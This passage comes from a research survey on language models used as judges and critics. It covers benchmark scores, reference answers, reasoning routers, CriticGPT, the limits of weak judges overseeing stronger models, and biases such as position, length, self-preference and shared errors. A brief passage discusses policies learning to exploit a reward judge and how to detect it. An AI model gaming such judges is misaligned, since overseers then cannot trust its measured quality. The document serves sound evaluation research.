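Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared adjusting a judge on a schedule with adjusting it after errors. GPT-5.4-nano scored 500 turns of customer-service chats from 1 to 5, and the mix of good and bad responses changed abruptly after turn 214. When a stronger model rewrote the rubric on a fixed schedule, the judge's average error was 0.53 points. The error fell to 0.47 when rewrites were triggered by high error over the last 20 turns, but a slower trigger did worse than the schedule, at 0.56. Just after the change, the judge with scheduled rewrites was about 12% less accurate than one with the original prompt, so tuning to recent material can make a judge less accurate when the material changes. The system received a human score for every turn immediately, which few real services could provide.

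When a critic supplies the reward for training, the model it judges keeps changing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore updates one of its reward models at every training step. Such frequent updates may not always be necessary. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a fixed judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy of a small 1.7B policy throughout a short run of 100 steps, with no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. For longer runs, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for shifts in the scores, growing disagreement between judges, and high rewards that independent checks do not support.

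## Whether a judge must be able to solve the task

As generators improve, judges have to grade more answers to questions they might not be able to answer themselves. They can still do this when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand is slow, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. If most judging worked this way, a small critic could oversee a much stronger model.

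Many answers can't be checked with such a shortcut. When two responses recommend different drugs for the same patient, a judge that can't identify the right drug can only compare how convincing the responses sound, and it may reward a fluent wrong answer.

### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions behind JudgeBench, then judge its pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

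| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

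(The original table gives Llama's maths score as 63.27%, which is impossible on 56 questions but equals 62 out of 98, the number of reasoning questions. The figure above assumes that the two columns changed places.)

The models rank in the same order on both tasks, and three of the four have nearly equal overall scores. The prompt may explain part of this, because it required each judge to write its own answer before comparing the responses. A judge that then picks the response closest to its own answer will be right about as often as it solves the problem.

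All four models were better at judging maths answers than at solving the problems, though Llama by only one question, and all were worse at judging code than at writing it. Tan and colleagues infer that logical errors in maths are easier to spot than faults in a program. The samples were small (56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs), so the direction of these differences is more certain than their size.

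Another 270 pairs came from questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of GPT-4o, had given both right and wrong answers. On these new pairs, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The new pairs were therefore a little harder in general and much harder for Claude, which had answered the questions inconsistently. Either Claude didn't know the answers, or it mistook its own wrong answers for right ones.

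Going by the coding scores, a model that can solve a problem won't necessarily judge answers to it well either. *S2J* (2025) trains a judge to narrow the gap between solving and judging, and reports that this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on RewardBench from 79.1% to 86.0%, with the largest gain on the hard chat questions.

### JudgeBench scores from 2024 to 2026

The table groups JudgeBench scores by the year each judge appeared.

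| Year | Fine-tuned critics | Untuned open judges | Frontier judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Prometheus 2 8x7B, 40.3%; Skywork-Critic 70B, 57.4% | Llama-3.1-70B, 52.3%; Llama-3.1-405B, 56.9% | GPT-4o, 56.6%; o1-preview, 75.4% |
| 2025 | J1-Llama-70B, 60.0%; *RLBFF* judge, 81.4% | DeepSeek-R1, 73.1% | o3-mini at high effort, 80.9% |
| 2026 | J1-Qwen-32B, 71.4%; JudgePanel 14B, 74.5% | Kimi-K3, 93.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 93.1%; Claude Opus 5.5, 94.7% |

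Skywork-Critic 70B scored about eight points higher in Qian and colleagues' study than in Tan and colleagues', so differences of a few points between studies mean little here.

The critics that imitated GPT-4 did badly from the start. Prometheus 2 7B scored 34.9%, and JudgeLM 7B scored 25.1%, about what a judge would get by guessing independently at each showing. Skywork-Critic scored higher than the Llama models it was built on, by 12.6 points at 8B and 5.1 at 70B. In September 2025, a judge trained with *RLBFF* (2025), a method for teaching judges to apply principles the user chooses, briefly led with 81.4%. The general models of 2026 have since scored well above that, and one of the best is open.

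These newer models are also much better at solving the questions, so their scores don't show that a judge can assess answers to questions it can't solve. Some of the models may have seen the questions in training, since Tan and colleagues drew them from public datasets.

The best evidence that checking can be easier than solving comes from reward models that give each response a number without writing anything. Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.3%, ahead of GPT-4o, which had written the responses. Its base model scored only 40.9%. Tan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one. Part of the advantage may come from scoring each response separately, which also helped the 8B version of J1. On coding, though, four of the five reward models Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50%. The version of the *RLBFF* judge that returns only a number did better overall,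 at 76.3%, and takes less than a tenth of a second per task.

A judge that relies on text similarity does no better than chance. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a decision model that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. The model scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, and extra training added only six points.

### What a reference answer changes

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, separated what a judge knows from how well it compares texts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under a particular accounting standard. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, collected 1,200 responses from six models, and had three experts mark each response. They left out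 the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. The table shows how closely four of them agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when choosing between a correct and an incorrect response.

| Judge | Had the judge answered the question correctly? | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
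|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, judges were much worse on questions they had got wrong themselves. Giving them the expert's answer restored most of the lost agreement on the same questions and responses. This suggests that the judges did worse mainly because they didn't know the answer, rather than because responses to harder questions are more difficult to compare.

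*Do Before You Judge* proposes having a judge answer the question first and use that answer as its reference. In Krumdick and colleagues' results, this helped all five judges on questions they could answer and none on questions they couldn't. A judge can't reliably identify which questions it can answer.

A wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 when given the expert's answer, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.50 with a reference from another question. When people edited the expert's answer to end in a mistake, kappa fell to 0.21, because judges rejected correct responses that contradicted the edited answer. Occasionally a judge detected the mistake and overruled the reference.

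Such mistakes occur in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for maths and reasoning questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. But experts need not write every reference. GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct gave a kappa of 0.61, and the margin of error overlaps with that of expert-written references.

With a good reference, a weaker judge only has to compare two answers, as the decision models did. Qwen2.5-7B with an expert's answer could outperform GPT-4o without one. In the more recent *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which used questions about perovskite solar cells, Qwen3-14B with the answer key reached a kappa of 0.673, while Claude Opus without it reached 0.557 and rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. Many answers depended on dataset statistics that Claude could not verify.

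Even with the key, Qwen's verdicts distorted the final result. It rejected 16.6% of correct answers and accepted 10.3% of wrong ones, but only 20.4% of the answers were correct. The accuracy it reported was therefore

20.4% × 83.4% + 79.6% × 10.3% ≈ 25.2%

which is nearly five points too high, although it was stricter than the key on correct answers.

Reference answers matter less when the judge already has enough knowledge. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 agreed most closely with human graders (kappa 0.746), ahead of two Claude Sonnet models. It reached that score with a prompt that included a reference, but a plain prompt did about as well overall. A prompt that included a reference and also asked for step-by-step reasoning did worse than either.

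### When written reasoning helps

A judge that reasons before giving a verdict can work out the answer itself. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by running the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and by comparing an ordinary Llama model with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The last column shows the reasoning judge's approximate token use as a multiple of the non-reasoning judge's.

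| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 19 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 6.4 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 79.9% | 12.6 | 4.1 times |

Across JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, reasoning helped most in maths and coding. In safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one maths pair, the deciding calculation was ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 8, where the brackets mean rounding down. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the response with the more detailed explanation, which had miscounted, but when it reasoned, it did the calculation and chose the other. On a medical question about which tuning fork to use to test a patient's sense of vibration, the judge chose correctly without reasoning, but reasoning led it to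 choose the wrong response.

OpenAI's o3-mini followed a similar pattern in Tan and colleagues' tests. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 20 points on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs and 17 on coding, but by less than five on knowledge, where more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Zhang and colleagues write that larger judges have less room for improvement because they already get more pairs right without reasoning. Among the Qwen3 models, though, the gain was larger at 8B than at 4B.

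Since reasoning helps only some verdicts, they trained a router to decide when to use it. A separate model turns the question and both responses into embeddings, and a small neural network uses these to estimate whether reasoning is worth the tokens. Leaving aside some weights, the rule it learns to approximate is

P(reason) = σ( [Δr − λ · Δc] / β )

Here Δr is the expected gain in accuracy, Δc the extra cost, λ the weight the router gives that cost, and σ the function that turns any number into a probability. A small β pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. If reasoning costs six times as much as a plain verdict, Δc is 5, and with λ = 0.02 the router favours reasoning only when the expected gain exceeds 10 percentage points. During training, λ rises when the total cost is over budget and falls when it is under.

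New material may differ from the training data, so training gives extra weight to examples that the router handles badly. Training can also give extra weight to expensive examples to protect the budget, but Zhang and colleagues turned this option off for their main tests.

With the Llama pair, the router scored 80.4% at 2.45 times the cost of plain verdicts. Reasoning every time scored slightly lower and cost 4.12 times as much as plain verdicts. Choosing at random when to reason scored 73.0% at the same cost as the router. On the Qwen3 models, the best of three earlier routing methods trailed the router by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on model size, and two of the three cost less than the router at every size. Asking the judge whether it needed to reason was useless, because the Qwen3 models answered yes more than 99% of the time.

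### Critiques and the bugs they invent

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so its critique should be tested separately. Finding the fault is also harder than choosing the better response. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) asked models which steps in a piece of reasoning were wrong. On a measure that rewards finding bad steps without flagging good ones, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 69.4, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Opus 4.6 flagged a step it was usually right, but it found only 62.5% of the faults.

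*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. The model, from the GPT-4 family, read a question and a piece of code and commented on specific lines. To make training data, contractors hid subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the same code, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded expert.

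CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code for a median of about 50 minutes. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times the pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. On code with mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

It also invented bugs and complained about trifles much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues managed this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking the one with the highest value of

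reward model score + m × number of comments

where a larger m favours longer critiques. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person who could see the critique agreed that the problem was serious. Without critiques, a second rater found an equally serious problem in only 6% of the examples rated flawless. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's usefulness, because the first group contains only examples it had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some raters.

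All these tests depend on what people think of a critique. A more direct test gives the critique to the generator and measures whether the revised answer is better:

gain = wrong answers fixed − right answers broken

If 60 of 100 answers are right at first, and a critic's comments lead the generator to fix 15 wrong answers and spoil 6 right ones, 69 will be right after revision. A second critic that finds more faults but also invents more might lead the generator to fix 20 and spoil 15, leaving 65 right. A fair test also needs a group of answers that the generator revises without a critique, since it may correct some mistakes by trying again. In the shadow puzzle above, Prometheus rightly gave a wrong answer the lowest score but stated another wrong answer in its feedback, which would pass a test of scores but fail a test of revisions.

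McAleese and colleagues describe an even more demanding test as ideal: train one model with critic-assisted labels and another without, then compare the code they write. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They note that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent errors. In their reading of earlier work, models improved their answers more reliably with some outside information than by criticising themselves unaided. This fits the results with reference answers.

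### When the generator is stronger than every judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out what happens when the model under test is better than its judge. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while Model B gets the same 80 and 15 more. The judge marks all those extra correct answers as wrong, and each model's remaining wrong answers as right because it made the same mistakes.

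| Model | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 + 15 = 95 |
| B | 95 | 80 + 5 = 85 |

The better model gets the lower score, although the judge marks both models correctly 80% of the time. Real models don't overlap this neatly, but the effect is still visible. An answer key from Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on the exam questions in MMLU, badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models.

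The usual remedy is to buy some expert labels and use them to correct the judge. The evaluator takes the judge's average score on a large number N of responses, then adds the average difference between expert and judge on a small number n:

estimate = (1/N) Σ s̃ + (1/n) Σ (s − s̃)

where s is the expert's mark (1 or 0) and s̃ the judge's. This removes the bias, and a refined version weights the judge's marks by how informative they are. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better than this refined version. It has the same effect as multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

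1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the expert's. If the judge's marks are right no more often than the model under test is, and at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and the factor is at most 2. An evaluator with 500 expert labels could then do no better than one with 1,000 and no judge, even with millions of free verdicts. In the example with models A and B, ρ² is about 0.01, so the judge is worth about 1% more labels. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

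The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, but an evaluator can sometimes make judging easier. In *SLMJURY*, Phi-4 had an answer key and was right far more often than the models whose answers it marked, so the limit did not apply. Running a program's tests also makes judging easier, and a critic may help experts label more accurately. But somebody has to write or verify the answer key, which becomes harder as the questions approach the edge of what experts know.

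## Inconsistency, bias and errors shared with the models judged

In the example with models A and B, the judge marked wrong answers as right because it had made the same mistakes. A verdict can also depend on things that have little to do with quality, such as the order of the responses, their length, or which model wrote them. These errors don't average out over many verdicts the way random errors tend to.

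### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it tends to pick whichever response it reads first, or whichever it reads second. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured this by showing judges pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. In 794 of them it picked the summary shown second both times, and in only one did it pick the summary shown first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 142 pairs, and its position bias was much weaker.

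The direction of a judge's position bias can change with the task. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second summary, by 273 pairs to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A correction that works on one task could therefore make a judge worse on another.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 general models on MT-Bench, as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to one position. It ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B, which therefore chose its favoured position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.4 points and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. (Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning where they could, so GPT-5.4 may do better in normal use.)

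A small average preference for one position can hide many contradictions, because pairs on which a judge favours the first response cancel out pairs on which it favours the second. The share of verdicts that change when the responses are swapped counts these contradictions directly. Its median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. They also judged about 96% of JudgeBench pairs correctly, which may explain why the order affected them less. Inconsistency can be much higher on long responses. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

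### Length bias

A judge has length bias if it prefers longer responses whether or not the extra text adds anything. For example, Zheng and colleagues' padded lists misled GPT-3.5 in 91.3% of cases.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in newer models. The correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn that this result applies to one prompt and one way of measuring. Values so close to zero are also hard to interpret, because a longer response often contains more of what the user asked for, and we might expect even a fair judge to show some correlation.

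Tests that control the content are better evidence of length bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) cites an experiment on medical answers in which long responses still received high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Length bias may be weak in ordinary comparisons but still matter in some settings.

### Fifteen pairs in both orders

Feng and colleagues designed SAGE to measure a judge's consistency without labels. It has 650 questions, most from RewardBench 2 and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge sees every pair in both orders, so it gives 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six answers, so the answers are closer in quality.

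Let y_ij be the verdict when answer i comes first: 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge gives opposite values in the two orders, so the instability rate is

IPI = (1/15) Σ 1[y_ij ≠ −y_ji]

summed over the 15 pairs. A rate of 0.2 means that the judge contradicted itself on three of them.

The second measure is the smallest number of verdicts one would have to change to make all 30 fit a single ranking, with ties allowed:

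TOV = min over rankings of Σ 1[y_ij ≠ p_ij]

where p_ij is the verdict that the ranking implies, and the sum covers both orders. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever the order. Its instability rate on these pairs is zero, but no ranking fits its verdicts. Reversing one preference fixes this, which means changing two verdicts, one in each order.

The table gives results for the hard set, averaged over the questions.

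| Judge | Type | Instability rate | Unstable pairs out of 15 | Ranking violations out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Frontier | 0.250 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untuned open | 0.388 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Frontier | 0.436 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Fine-tuned, from Llama-3.1-8B | 0.440 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | Fine-tuned, from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.528 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
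| Llama-3.1-8B | Untuned open | 0.573 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned, from Mistral-7B | 0.592 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Untuned open | 0.765 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untuned open | 0.815 | 12.2 | 12.4 |

Judge training made five of the six critics that Feng and colleagues tested more consistent than their base models. The exception was the 3B JudgeLRM, whose inconsistency rate rose from 0.687 to 0.757. Training reduced Prometheus 2's unstable pairs from 11.5 to 8.9, but Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model with no judge training, had slightly fewer, at 8.6. Qwen3-4B, which is newer still and half the size of Llama-3.1-8B, was more consistent than all six critics and GPT-5-Chat.

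A judge that picked a winner at random each time it was shown a pair, never declaring a tie, would contradict itself on 7.5 pairs on average. Several judges did worse, so they must have leaned towards one position or often declared a tie in only one of the two orders.

Feng and colleagues write that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 both fail to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Their results support this for Gemini, but the rate for GPT-5-Chat is 44%. On the easy set, the two models contradicted themselves on only 1.1 and 2.1 pairs. A judge that looks stable when comparing different models may therefore be unstable when choosing between several answers from one policy.

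The count of ranking violations adds little information beyond the instability rate. Every unstable pair requires at least one change, so Gemini's 3.8 unstable pairs account for most of its 4.1 violations.

### Why consistency is not accuracy

A judge that always picked the longer answer would have an instability rate of zero and no ranking violations, however often it was wrong. If the six answers have a correct ranking, a judge with four violations must have given at least four wrong verdicts out of 30, but it may have given many more.

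A judge's consistency is still some evidence of its accuracy. Across 13 general models, the instability rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2's labels, though making a particular judge more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. Consistency across repeated runs of the same prompt is even less informative. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B had the highest reliability across repeated runs of any judge, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias.

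Feng and colleagues also applied SAGE to people. Twenty graduate-level annotators judged answers to a sample of 50 questions. Their instability rate was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332, or about five pairs out of 15, on the hard set. Feng and colleagues see this as evidence that human judgment is a fragile gold standard, but they gave the two orders of each pair to different people so nobody could remember an earlier choice. If one person prefers A and another prefers B, the pair counts as unstable even if neither would change their mind.

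The human figure therefore includes disagreement between people, while a model's figure measures only its disagreement with itself. A rate of 0.332 means two people agreed on about 67% of pairs, which is close to the agreement rates in AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench. Gemini-2.5-Pro's lower rate of 0.250 doesn't show that it is more consistent than an individual person.

### Preference for one's own answers

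Self-preference means that a judge favours answers it wrote itself. Ansari and colleagues measured it with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For every answer, they calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

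All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias persisted when the judges had no rubric, and telling them which model wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places.

Part of the 1.22 comes from the other judges, because each one pushes the remaining answers down when it moves its own up. If every judge moves its own answer up by d places, the other seven answers fall by d/7 places on average, and the measured bias is d + d/7. A bias of 1.22 then means that d is about 1.07.

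Comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer keeps a model from looking biased merely because it writes good answers and ranks them highly. The comparison doesn't show which judge is right. A model that recommends a certain drug will probably also judge that recommendation to be correct, and sometimes it will be.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from illegitimate self-preference, where it is worse. They also point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To test for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and calculated

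excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

with the same better answer as the alternative in both cases.

On questions about long texts, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 28.8%, an excess of only 6.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a similar chance, 33.5%, but its excess was −7.6 points, so it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

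The remaining bias may be larger in stronger models. On AlpacaEval, the excess was around zero for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3B, 4.9 points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B. These figures depend on the judgments of three other LLMs, which decided which answers were worse. But *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found a similar pattern on questions with checkable answers. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

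That study also found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this when they applied their control. Reasoning may help mainly by letting the judge discover its mistake, which would make it less likely to pick a wrong answer, whether its own or another model's.

### Preference leakage

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that judges prefer text they would have been likely to write themselves. If so, a judge can favour its own writing without recognising it, and should also favour text from other models that write like it.

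Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with models trained on a judge's outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of two small models on each set of answers, which gave every large model its own "students". The large models then judged the students against one another. For two judges i and j, the leakage score is

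PLS = ½ · [ (W_ii − A_i)/A_i + (W_jj − A_j)/A_j ]

where W_ii is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and A_i is the average of the win rates that this student gets from the two judges. If each student wins 60% of the time with its teacher as judge and 40% with the other judge, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

The table shows how the score for Mistral-7B students trained on data from GPT-4o or Gemini depended on the judge's relationship to the model that generated the data.

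| Link between judge and source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source fine-tuned on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company but another series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

Not every pair of judges showed leakage, and the leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B was close to zero for both kinds of student. Because the score compares two judges with each other, it can't show which was closer to the truth.

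The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their students, but the answers did carry traces of the teacher, which a small classifier identified 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score was only 5.2% for students that learned from the judge's preferences through DPO rather than from its answers through SFT.

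Critics trained on GPT-4's output, such as Prometheus, could have the same problem when they grade a model that was also trained on GPT-4's answers. In that case, a user who chose an open critic to avoid depending on OpenAI may still get OpenAI's preferences.

The strength of this effect is uncertain, because Li and colleagues did not test such a critic. In their experiments on inheritance, the data source learned from the judge, whereas Prometheus, a judge, learned from the data source. The design of the Feedback Collection may weaken the effect, because GPT-4 wrote both the good and the bad responses, so Prometheus could not infer the score from GPT-4's style alone. Critics such as J1, which learn from pairs with a known better response, depend less on a teacher model's preferences, but they may still favour text that resembles their base model's output.

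### Judges that make the same mistakes

Two models can share errors without either having learned from the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models on multiple-choice questions with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and chance agreement is what that probability would be for two independent models with the same accuracies. When both models are wrong, only choosing the same option raises the value.

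Goel and colleagues had nine open models judge free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this was not limited to models from the same family. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged.

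Goel and colleagues use the term "affinity bias" for judges giving higher scores to models similar to themselves, but much of this may come from shared errors. A judge that makes the same error as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer correct, whichever model wrote it. Goel and colleagues note that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

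Excluding a judge's own answers from a benchmark is therefore not enough to make the judge impartial. The problem may also grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

### Swapping the order

Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant bias towards one position and reveals which verdicts are unstable. It has no effect on length bias, self-preference or shared mistakes. The user also has to decide how to treat contradictory verdicts, and calling them ties, the usual solution, creates new problems.

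*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied this solution to Llama-3.1-70B and examined sets of five responses. Some verdicts still conflicted in 15.2% of the sets, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o. For instance, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C.

TrustJudge uses the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better and answer B 15% when A comes first, but 40% and 55% when B comes first. The usual method records a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities, 1.20 for A and 0.70 for B, and picks A. This reduced the share of conflicting sets to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.0% for GPT-4o. Llama's accuracy improved less, from 80.4% to 81.6%.

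Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with its pairwise choice in 23.3% of pairs, often because two responses of different quality got the same score. If one response gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a 5, and another gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a 3, the most likely score is 4 for both, but their average scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Using such averages on a 100-point scale reduced the conflicts to 14.9% of pairs.

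Both methods need the probabilities that the judge assigns to its output tokens. Most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not supply them. This gives open judges an advantage, whether or not they are fine-tuned.

### Fixing the rubric in advance

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges contradict themselves partly because they change their criteria from pair to pair. A judge might reward detail when one answer is unusually thorough, then reward brevity in the next comparison. To prevent this, they had the judge write one rubric per question before comparing any answers, then use it for all 15 pairs. This reduced the instability rate by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%.

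These are relative reductions, so a judge with six unstable pairs would still have about five. The baseline was judging without a rubric, so some of the benefit may come from having written criteria at all, rather than from keeping them fixed.

A rubric also does little to reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found the bias both with and without a rubric, and they cite earlier work in which it persisted even when the criteria were objective yes-or-no questions. A judge that shares a factual error with the generator can apply an item such as "the dose is correct" as written and still score it wrongly.

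### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority or average verdict of several models, in the hope that their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such votes are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes is roughly

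n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

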